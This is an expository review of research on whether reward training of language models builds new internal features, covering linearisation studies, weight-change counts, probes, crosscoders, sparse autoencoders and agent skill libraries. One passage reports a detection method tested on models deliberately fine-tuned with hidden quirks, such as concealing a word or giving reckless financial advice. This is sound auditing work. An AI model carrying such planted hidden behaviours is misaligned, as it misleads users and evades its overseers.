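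Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training *lazy* when the network and its linear approximation stay close until training stops. The network's features hardly change in this regime, whereas in the *feature-learning regime* they do change and the approximation fails. Chizat and colleagues trained small networks on data produced by another network with three hidden units. Training found those three units when the starting weights were small. When they were large, the network fitted the training examples almost perfectly while its weights barely moved, but it did worse on new inputs.

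The lazy network started from random weights, so it could not do the task beforehand. Lazy training therefore shows only that a network learned without building new features, not that it already had the ability. Random features are a poor basis for handling new inputs. A pretrained language model starts with much better features, so it may improve a great deal without changing them.

### How close reward-trained models stay

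Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested whether RLVR is lazy. They took released models, put the actual changes in weights into the formula above, and worked out the probabilities that the linear approximation would give to each next token. They then measured how far these were from the trained model's own probabilities with the *KL divergence*:

> KL = average of ln(p/q).

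Here p is the trained model's probability for a token, q is the approximation's, and the average is over tokens that the trained model would write. A divergence of 0.05 means p is typically about 5 per cent higher than q, while at 12.7 p is typically more than 300,000 times q.

| Starting model | Trained model | Trained on | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Examples, mixed subjects | 12.73 |
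| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Rewards, mathematics | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | Rewards, programming | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Examples, mathematics and programming | 17.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Rewards, mathematics | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | Rewards, mathematics | 0.052 |

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the features had moved by finding the directions along which each layer's activity varied most, before and after training, and measuring the angle between the two sets. The angles were consistently small after RLVR and much larger after training on examples. They also calculated how strongly a small training step on one input would change the output for another. RLVR barely changed these effects, so the trained model would probably generalise from a new example much as the base model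 would. But both measurements could miss a new feature that is active on only a few inputs.

The divergences also need a baseline, because the approximation would be perfect if training had changed nothing. A tester should also report how far the trained model is from the base model. That distance may be small, since the base and reward-trained models that Zhang and colleagues compared usually gave the highest probability to the same next token.

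Small differences at each token also add up. A divergence of 0.05 per token comes to 300 over an answer of 6,000 tokens, so the approximation could nearly match the trained model at every step and still write very different answers. A more direct test would be to have the approximation write whole answers and count how many problems it solves.

### Text the model might have written itself

The models in the table differ in much besides the type of training, so that may not be the only reason the networks trained with rewards moved very little and those trained on examples moved a long way. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder both start from the first example-trained model in the table, so they had already learned from examples to reason at length before their reward training began. Klear-Reasoner and GT-Qwen3 share a starting model, but their developers used different data and different amounts of training.

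In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made a fairer comparison by training dozens of copies of one model on the same prompts. At equal accuracy on the new task, training on examples moved the model's answers further from the base model's than RLVR did, and made it forget more of its other abilities. The difference came from the text used in training. A model fine-tuned on answers written by a reward-trained model learned as much and forgot as little as the reward-trained model had. RLVR uses the model's own attempts, which it was already fairly likely to produce, whereas examples from elsewhere may contain wording it would hardly ever produce.

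The source of the text also affects how many weights change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers left about 91 per cent of its weights unchanged. A method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers left under 8 per cent unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. Developers can also make training on examples lazy by penalising movement away from the starting weights, as *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The large divergences in the table therefore do not show that the example-trained models learned more, because part of the movement may be imitation of somebody else's wording.

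RLVR is also linear in the sense that weights follow roughly straight lines during training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a straight line accounted for about 80 per cent of a typical weight's variation during RLVR, compared with about 40 per cent when researchers trained the same base model on examples. This does not show that training was lazy, because a weight can move far enough along a straight line to change what the features represent.

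### Counting the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues examined released models trained with rewards or preferences, and found that this training had left between 68 and 96 per cent of the weights unchanged. Training on examples left 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. The researchers then repeated one reward-training run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model ended up with nearly the same weights as the original and scored 72 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 70 for the original. Changing the other weights was therefore unnecessary, although the researchers had to finish the full training to find out which ones mattered.

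Only 23 per cent of that model's 7 billion weights changed, but that is still about 1.6 billion weights. The changes to each weight matrix also pointed in nearly as many independent directions as the matrix allows, so training did not just shift the weights along a few directions.

Many weights also appear unchanged only because of rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so a change from 1 to 1.001 disappears. When Shenfeld and colleagues used a more precise format, the models performed identically, but none of the weights stayed unchanged. Rounding isn't the whole explanation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that many training systems keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which small updates can accumulate. In *The Path Not Taken*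 (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that RLVR keeps making its larger changes in the same parts of a network. The changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict across five runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods.

Their counts include the two ProRL models, which trained for much longer than most. Shorter RLVR runs from the same starting model left 45 to 54 per cent of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 36 to 38 per cent for the ProRL runs. Longer training moved the network further, but we can't tell from the count whether the extra changes built anything new.

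The two kinds of training also overlap more than the averages suggest. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) list one example-trained model with 60 per cent of its weights unchanged and one reward-trained model with 47 per cent. They also found that separate reward-trained models had moved in almost unrelated directions from a shared start. When they merged two such models, the merged model did worse on school arithmetic than the two originals did on average. If both originals had been linear around their shared start, averaging their weights would have averaged their token scores, which should do little harm. These were not the models in Nguyen and colleagues' table, but the result is a reason to doubt that every reward-trained model is lazy.

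### Training thirteen numbers

Researchers can also limit in advance how much training can change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze every weight of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 added numbers. Each number sets the strength of a fixed, random pattern of changes to several weight matrices. The patterns are built from the directions in which those matrices already have the most effect.

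RLVR raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent with these 13 numbers, and to 95 per cent with 120. Training on example solutions reached only 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model has to absorb every detail of an example because it isn't shown which ones matter, whereas a reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded.

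Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, which is far too little to store solutions to the test problems or much new mathematics. By Rule and Piantadosi's measure, the model needed at most about 208 bits from outside to select the improved behaviour, plus a few for the choice of training settings. This limit is more informative than a count of changed weights, because the 13 numbers can alter a great many weights.

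Morris and colleagues explain the gain by saying that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Much of the rise from 76 per cent may simply reflect the prompt or the answer format, since the same model, before any training, scored 88 per cent on GSM8K in the set-up they used for harder tests.

The harder tests are more informative. The model averaged 40 per cent across six sets of problems before training, 50 after training 13 numbers, 53 after training 196, and 55 when all 7.6 billion weights could change. Small updates fell further behind full training on the hardest problems. With 392 trained numbers, a version specialised in mathematics went from 13 to 27 per cent on the 2024 AIME, but it reached 40 per cent with full training. That test has only 30 problems, so the gap is uncertain. Llama models generally needed about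 ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. All the tests were in mathematics.

### Few decisions with large effects

Training can also make only a small change to what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the gain from RLVR by inserting a few of the trained model's tokens into a base model's output. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the inserted tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Openings and signs of reflection, such as "Wait", made up less than 3 per cent.

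When Zhang and colleagues added such words without the trained model's help, by forcing the base model to write "Wait" at positions picked by a fixed rule, its pass@1 fell from 10 to 4.5 per cent. The benefit depends on where the words go, and they suggest that RLVR may improve a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong. If so, the few decisions could depend on a distinction between sound and faulty steps that the base model made poorly or not at all.

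Each borrowed token also influences everything the base model writes after it. The answers with borrowed tokens were nearly twice as long as those the base model wrote alone. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish whether RLVR creates lines of reasoning that the base model lacked.

### Hard problems and longer training

If RLVR is lazy, it should struggle with problems that the base model's features suit poorly. Nguyen and colleagues first tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, because they could control everything it had seen. They made some digits rarer than others in the first stage of training. The greater the imbalance, the longer later reward training took to master the rare digits, and the fewer weights it changed.

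They then used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 7,500 competition problems. After an initial round of RLVR, they dropped the problems the model still never solved, sorted the rest by success rate, and trained fresh copies on the easy or the hard ones. The copy trained only on hard problems made little progress on them, but its pass@128 on other tests held up better than that of the copies trained on easy problems or on the full set. The figures are percentages after 512 training steps.

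| Trained on | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hard problems expand what a model can solve. The table supports this only weakly, because the gains over the base model are about 1 point and 0.2 points, the Minerva score falls, and each row comes from a single run. When they repeated the experiment with Llama, the model trained on hard problems scored below its base model on two of the three tests, though still above the model trained on all problems. It is safer to conclude that a model loses fewer of its existing solutions when it trains on hard problems than when it trains on all problems.

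The result was clearer when Nguyen and colleagues continued training on hard problems to 2,048 steps. Overall pass@128 fell because the model forgot easier problems, but it rose steadily on problems that the base model had never solved. Choosing only problems that the base model failed favours any trained model, as in Yang's study, but the copy trained on all problems had the same advantage and gained less. Over the same period, the linear approximation began to lose accuracy.

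This is the study's best evidence that a network solves new problems as it leaves the lazy regime, although longer training could have caused both changes independently. It also suggests why studies of RLVR report conflicting pass@k results. On familiar mathematics, the model can forget more easy problems than it gains hard ones, while on unfamiliar tasks the base model solves few problems that training could make it forget.

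### What a small change can hide

A very small change can still produce a new combination of old features. Suppose a network has a feature that equals 1 for red things, another that equals 1 for square things, and a unit that switches on when their sum exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 0.99, the unit responds to anything red or square. Raising the threshold by 0.02, to 1.01, turns the "or" into "and", so the unit responds only to red squares. If nothing else in the network could pick out red squares within the budget, the network can now draw a distinction that it could not draw before.

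Conversely, a large change in the weights may add nothing. In the network with two weights, doubling u and halving v leaves every output the same, and repeating this can move the weights as far as you like from where they started. Training a model on solutions written by others can also change its weights a lot while mainly teaching it their writing style.

A long distance is therefore weak evidence of new capacity. A small change is much stronger evidence that the model already had the features it needed. If a 208-bit update recovers most of a gain on problems the model has not seen, the base model almost certainly had those features, and training cannot have added much knowledge. The update may still have combined the features in a new way, or allowed the model to reach results that the base model could not reach within its budget. To rule that out, a tester has to get the base model to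 produce the same results, or find the combination already present in its internal activity.

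## Looking for new features inside the model

To show that training gave a model a new feature, a tester has to establish four things:

1. Researchers can read the information from the trained model's internal activity.
2. The model uses that information.
3. The base model lacked it.
4. The model's improvement depends on it.

Checking first whether the trained model uses a feature saves work, because if it doesn't, there is little point in asking whether the base model had it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls information *inert* if researchers can read it but it doesn't affect the model's response.

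### Reading a board from a list of moves

Researchers usually read information from a network with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's activity. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves. Othello players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any opposing discs they trap. A list of moves shows where players put discs but not what colour each disc is now, so a reader has to work out the colours.

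Li and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the network's activations partway through a game, whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. A powerful probe might reach that accuracy by computing the board itself, even if the network hadn't, so the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. That probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time, which shows that training had made the board much easier to decode from the activations.

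These probes were small neural networks. Simpler *linear* probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, were wrong about a fifth of the time. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes work very well if they predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. The network has to predict both players' moves, so "mine" and "theirs" are more useful categories. So when a probe fails, the tester may just have looked for the wrong distinction.

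To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activity partway through a game until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions contained about 2.7 errors per board without the change and about 0.1 with it. This *intervention* worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was not relying on memorized positions from its training.

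### A network that learned to add

The clearest case of a new feature comes from a small network that learned *modular addition*, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon answered all of those correctly, but it failed on the rest. Thousands of training rounds later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

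Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network did its sums. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, and it adds angles with the school formula

> cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and the matching formula for sines. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score of roughly

> Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. If the network used only k = 1, the next number along would score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. It used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, these give the correct answer a score of 5 and the next number about −2.

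Once the researchers knew the parts of the algorithm, they looked for them in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies from each copy's output and measured how well it still answered the training pairs. For the first 1,400 rounds or so, this made little difference because the network had memorised those answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 rounds, removing the frequencies hurt its performance more and more, so the network was coming to rely on the general algorithm. Its test scores were still poor because the memorised answers were interfering. Over the next few thousand rounds, a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers, and the test scores rose sharply.

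This case meets all four conditions. The researchers could read the circles from the network and showed that its answers depended on them. The memorising network had not yet formed the circles, and success on unseen pairs required them. The memorising network also had no slow procedure for working out unseen sums, so the change was not compilation. A behavioural test at 9,000 rounds would have found only memorisation, although most of the general algorithm was already in place.

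But the researchers had to understand the finished network before they knew what to measure in the earlier copies. Their network also had only one layer, a single task and random starting weights, whereas a language model starts reward training with a huge number of features that nobody has listed.

### Splitting activity into features

A *sparse autoencoder* finds candidate features without being told what to look for. At each layer, a language model's activity is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, but the model seems to represent far more things than that. It can do so by giving them overlapping directions, which works as long as few of them are present at once. The autoencoder learns a long dictionary of directions and approximates the activity h as

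> h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength in the current text. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activity accurately with nearly all the strengths at zero. For a French recipe, it might use 3 times one direction plus 2 times another. Researchers would find that the first direction is active in French text and the second in text about cooking, and label them "French" and "cooking". They can then add or remove a direction to see how the model's output changes.

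If researchers trained one dictionary on the base model and another on the trained model, feature 500 in one would have nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. The two dictionaries might also divide the same activity in different ways. A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works for a base model and a version fine-tuned for chat:

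1. Both models read the same text, and the researchers record their activity at the same layer.
2. An encoder turns the two recordings into a single set of strengths, f₁ to fₘ.
3. Two decoders use those strengths to reconstruct the two recordings. Each has its own direction for every feature.
4. The researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions.

If the base model's direction for a feature has a length near zero, the feature contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction of the base model, so it seems to belong to the chat model alone. With B for the length of the base direction and C for the length of the chat direction, the usual measure is

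> ½ × (1 + (C − B) / max(B, C)).

The measure equals 0 for a feature found only in the base model, 0.5 when the lengths are equal, and 1 for a feature found only in the chat model. If C is 2 and B is 0.1, the measure is 0.975. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" when this value is above 0.9.

### Features that only looked new

Minder and colleagues applied a crosscoder of the original design to Google's Gemma 2 2B. It labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them were also present in the base model. This is evidence against earlier researchers' suggestion that chat-only features were concepts the model acquired in fine-tuning.

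They trace the error to the penalty that the original design uses to limit the number of active features. For each feature, the penalty equals the feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. If a feature is present in the base model but weaker there, shrinking its base direction to zero may reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The feature then looks absent from the base model, although traces of it remain in the activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

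The other fault arises because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in both models, and both its directions have length 1. As a shared feature, its penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. If the crosscoder splits it into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each has a penalty of 1, so the total is still 2. Because splitting adds no penalty, the crosscoder can list one concept twice and label the chat-only copy as new.

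*Latent scaling* is a check for both faults. The tester takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiplier β that makes it fit the base model's activity best, by minimising

> Σ ‖β f(x) d − h(x)‖²

over many texts x, where d is the feature's chat direction and h is the base model's activity. The tester then finds the best multiplier for the chat model and divides the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. In a simple case where a feature is either fully present or absent, suppose it is active in 100 texts and the base model's activity contains the same direction in 60 of them. The ratio is then 0.6, however short the crosscoder has made the base direction.

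Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active instead of penalising their lengths. One shared feature uses less of this limit than two separate ones, so training favours the shared feature. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the latent-scaling check. They included features for questions about the model's own feelings, false statements by the user and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

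To see whether these features mattered, the researchers fed the base model's activity into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding the half of the top-ranked features that looked most specific to chat closed 50 per cent of this gap over the first nine words or word-parts of a reply, while adding the other half closed 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, ranking features by length did not identify the ones that mattered.

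Even the improved crosscoder misses a lot. Over whole replies, the chat model activity it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all its features together. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. If fine-tuning makes an existing "this is dangerous" feature respond to a new kind of request, the crosscoder may list the new pattern of activity as a separate feature.

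### Reserving space for differences

BatchTopK has the opposite bias, towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so it takes priority over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. Two designs from 2026 counter this bias by reserving part of the dictionary for features of a single model.

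Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reconstructs each model from that model's own features and the shared ones. They tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 50 of which were exclusive to each model. It found more of these exclusive concepts than the earlier designs, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, but it generally also produced more false positives. They consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety checks, where missing a difference is worse than investigating a false positive. False positives are the greater danger, however, when claiming that training created a concept.

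When space is reserved for each model's own features, a feature assigned to model A has a length of exactly zero in model B because the researchers fixed it there, so the zero is not evidence that B lacks the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore added an independent check. They fitted a linear map from one model's activity to the other's, used it to translate a feature, then steered each model with its own version and compared the effects. If the effects differ, the feature probably has no simple equivalent in the second model. They tested models from different developers, Llama and Qwen, but the same check would suit a base model and its trained version.

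*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) is designed to find the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes inside a model. It reserves 80 per cent of its dictionary for features that may differ between the original and fine-tuned models, and it has to predict the difference between the two models' activity from those features alone. It also trains on both models' activity as they read replies written by each, because the effects of fine-tuning are concentrated in those replies.

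They tried it on ten models that researchers had deliberately given a quirk, such as believing a false fact about baking, hiding the word "gold" or giving reckless financial advice. In all ten, it found a feature that was active in related text and affected the quirk when they steered with it. The best earlier design did so in six. When they compared two identical copies of a model, every reserved feature had nearly equal lengths in both (0.492 to 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 is equal), so the method produced no false difference.

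Kassem and colleagues then added the features they had found to the base models. When asked whether professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F, the base model correctly said no, but with the feature added it said yes. The feature for bad advice made other base models give harmful advice too. In these cases, fine-tuning seems to have switched on behaviour that the base model could already produce. The result was weaker for a model that had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. Adding the feature to its base model produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats, so the specific preference for cats may have come from the fine-tuning.

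A successful injection shows that the base model can respond to a direction, but the model may never produce that direction by itself. A tester who claims it does needs to find the direction in the base model's own activity, for example with latent scaling.

### Conspicuous features and useful ones

A feature can be specific to the trained model and still have little to do with its better scores. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned to reason at length from another model's solutions, replaced its MLPs (the parts of each layer that process one position in the text at a time) with the base model's, and trained small added components to make up the difference. Every feature in these components therefore describes something that fine-tuning changed.

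Only about 9 per cent of the features were clearly related to the style of a reasoning model, such as a feature that promotes the word "Wait". About 37 per cent responded to mathematics, science or code, and 48 per cent looked like the features of any language model. Hu and colleagues traced hesitation words to about 5,600 features, or 2.5 per cent of the total. When they removed these features, the answers became less than half as long, but accuracy did not fall on three of four tests. Someone who had found the "Wait" features first might have thought they explained the model's success.

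*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) describes a crosscoder trained on a base model and a reasoning model. The two models shared most of its features. Features found only in the reasoning model were more common among those that made the word "wait" less likely, and steering with some features made the model finish its answer or keep reasoning. So the differences affected how the model managed its reasoning, but this does not show that they improved its answers.

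Each of Hu and colleagues' features shows which texts the computation changed on, but not whether the base model already had the representations that the new computation uses.

### Following reward training through one dictionary

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked features in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights over 600 steps of RLVR. They saved a copy of the model every 50 steps, then trained a single sparse autoencoder on activity from all 13 copies, including the starting model. They kept the autoencoder fixed, so each of its 12,288 features represented the same direction at every stage.

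Most of the change involved about ten features near the model's output. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the symbols around formulas. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem. About 86 per cent of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

To test whether these features caused the better scores, Du and colleagues added the strengthened ones to the starting model's activity. They scored the answers with and without requiring a particular format. The figures are percentages.

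| | Correct and in the required format | In the required format | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 9.2 | 27.5 |
| Starting model with added features | 19.2 | 60.0 | 33.3 |
| After RLVR | 17.5 | 53.3 | 30.8 |

Du and colleagues report that the features recovered around 80 per cent of the gain. In this experiment the features recovered all of it, but the table shows the result for the best of four steering strengths, and the strongest reduced the score to zero. Most of the gain was in formatting. The model had been reaching many correct answers that the grader rejected, as Zhou and Li's base model probably had in the Countdown puzzles.

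Longer training had a larger effect. Another 2,000 steps raised the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. The researchers also identified a group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing these lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while removing a group of formatting features had little effect. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the base model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. These features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the base model. Training may therefore have taught the model to keep an existing computation going, which is hard to imitate by adding a constant.

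Du and colleagues used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and collected 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. When they let the base model try each problem 64 times, it solved all 29. This is good evidence that the base model could already solve these particular problems, but they were an easy case. Du and colleagues had selected them because the base model's most probable answer was wrong, and it still succeeded on an average of 23.5 per cent of attempts. The problems that Yang's base models had failed eight times in a row were a harder test.

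Worked examples in the prompt nearly closed the gap between the base model and the trained model on easy problems, but not on harder ones. On GSM8K, they raised the base model's score from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, while the trained model scored 76.0 per cent without examples. On MATH-500, they raised it only from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, while the trained model scored 61.4 per cent. The remaining gap might reflect only greater reliability, or it might partly reflect something new, and we cannot tell which from the features that Du and colleagues tracked.

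### What a fixed dictionary leaves out

A fixed dictionary can show old features growing stronger or weaker, but it can represent activity only with the directions it already has. Suppose it has one direction for "red" and another for "square", and training adds a feature for "heavy" at right angles to both. The strengths of "red" and "square" stay the same, and the new feature appears only in the part of the activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A tester who tracks only the listed features will report that nothing changed.

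Du and colleagues reduced this problem by including the trained copies when they built the dictionary, so it could in principle have learned a new direction. But the dictionary can use only 32 active features to represent each piece of activity, and its training favours those that reduce the total error most. A new feature that matters in only a few hard problems would reduce that total very little. The dictionary left about 52 per cent of the variation in the model's activity unexplained before the model's training and 54 per cent after it. The 2-point increase could reflect new structure or just a slightly worse fit.

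They also recorded the activity for the main comparison at the last word of the problem, before the model had written any of its answer. A feature that arises only partway through a calculation, such as one that detects a mistake in the previous line, would not be active there. They announce a test on artificial data with known new features, which the method needs, but give no results.

The tester could search for new features better by training a second dictionary on what the first one leaves out, looking for directions present only after the model's training, and checking them against the base model with latent scaling. If removing such a direction made the model fail the newly solved problems but still solve the old ones, the case for a new feature would be much stronger.

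### Features that form within a prompt

A model can also form new representations while its weights stay fixed, which makes it harder to claim that the base model lacked a particular representation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed familiar words such as "apple", "sand" and "bird" at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk around the grid, one square at a time, and listed the words they passed. Llama-3.1-8B was given this list and had to name a word that could come next. Nothing in its training connected these words, and the prompt never mentioned a grid.

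As the list grew, the model's activity for the 16 words rearranged itself until neighbours on the grid had similar activity. Park and colleagues measured this with the *Dirichlet energy*,

> E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where the sum covers each pair of neighbouring words and h is a word's average activity. A low value means that neighbours are close together. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. The model could have earned some of its score by copying pairs of words from earlier in the list, but the rise in accuracy did not match what copying would produce. In a preliminary intervention, changing the activity along the main directions of the map affected the model's ability to name a valid next word.

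The old meanings remained. When the researchers linked the days of the week in a scrambled order, the strongest directions in the model's activity still held the normal order, and weaker ones held the new order. The model nevertheless followed the new order once it had read enough, so a tester who looked only at the strongest directions would have missed the structure it was using.

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use such a map for anything else, giving three Gemma models and one OLMo model lists of the same kind. When the list began the model's own reply and the model only had to continue it, the models reliably named a valid next word. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and the reply came a few tokens later. The map in their activity was just as good in both cases, so a poor map does not explain the difference.

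In a harder test, the prompt gave the models the list and then about ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it. The models had to apply the rule to a new word. Even on the small grid, they were right only about 40 per cent of the time. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75 per cent, so these models could often learn the rule when they did not have to rely on their own map. The map was also less distinct in the activity for the examples than for the original list.

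Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words were arranged in a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when given the coordinates. When Lepori and colleagues asked them to describe the pattern behind a list, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size.

These maps suggest two ways that comparing a base model with a trained one can mislead testers. A base model that shows no sign of a feature in short prompts may form it after reading a thousand words of examples, so testers have to specify in the budget how much the model may read. A trained model may contain a readable map that guides its next word but doesn't help it answer a slightly different question, so an intervention on one task does not show that the model can use the same representation on another.

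## Testing agents that store skills and memories

An AI system can also improve while its weights stay fixed. An *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running code or clicking through web pages. When an agent finishes a task, it can save the successful procedure to a file. On later tasks, the software searches the saved files and either adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt or lets the model run them as code. Researchers call these procedures *skills* and a collection of them a *library*.

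*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill into a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a stopping condition, and a name and inputs by which the agent can call it. A skill for reading invoices might apply whenever the task includes a scanned invoice, list the steps for extracting the table, stop when the columns add up, and take the file name as its input. Jiang and colleagues liken skills to the stored rules in Soar and ACT-R. Like those rules, many skills are compiled shortcuts.

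But a library can also hold things that the model did not know, such as a correction from a user. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) treats the library as part of the agent's state and each change to it as learning, so the learner is the model and its library together. The library is easier to examine than a network's weights because a tester can read what the agent has stored, delete it, or give it to another agent.

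### When a new function pays for itself

Before language models could write useful code, systems such as DreamCoder and the later Stitch built libraries of functions by a strict rule. Both add a function when it shortens the programs they have already written by more than the function's own length. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how DreamCoder alternates between two phases. It first searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, then finds pieces that recur in those programs and adds them to its library for use in later searches. Stitch finds such pieces without listing every candidate.

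Suppose several drawing programs contain this piece, which has six symbols if we count words and numbers:

> forward 5 right 90 forward 5

A function called "corner" could replace it:

> corner side: forward side right 90 forward side

The definition takes eight symbols, and each call, such as "corner 5", takes two. If the piece occurs n times, it takes up 6n symbols without the function and 8 + 2n with it. With one use, the function makes the total longer (10 symbols instead of 6). It breaks even at two uses, and at three it saves 4 symbols (14 instead of 18). If s is the length of the piece, c the length of a call and d the length of the definition, a function pays for itself when

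> n × (s − c) > d.

Shorter programs are also easier to find. A drawing with two corners takes 12 symbols in the old language. If that language has ten symbols, there are 10^12 programs of that length. With "corner" as an eleventh symbol, the drawing takes only four symbols, and there are 14,641 (11^4) programs of that length. The new function is a compiled shortcut, but it lets a system that can try only a million programs find drawings it could not find before, just as chunks let the five-symbol mind form new thoughts. *HERAKLES* (2025) similarly argues that agents cannot reach some goals within any practical budget unless they reuse past learning.

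Storing a function is worthwhile only if the system reuses it, because a function used once adds more overhead than it saves. Developers working with language models often drop this strict rule and prompt the model to write functions that look useful.

### Counting reuse

An audit of a library therefore starts by counting how often the agent reuses each skill. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) did this for two systems whose developers had reported higher accuracy in mathematics. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs for the proof checker Isabelle and saves *lemmas*, smaller results that might help with other proofs. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas it had saved, only 1,233 were in the prompts that led to successful proofs, and just one appeared word for word in two solutions. A looser search, for lemma names alone, found only six cases of reuse.

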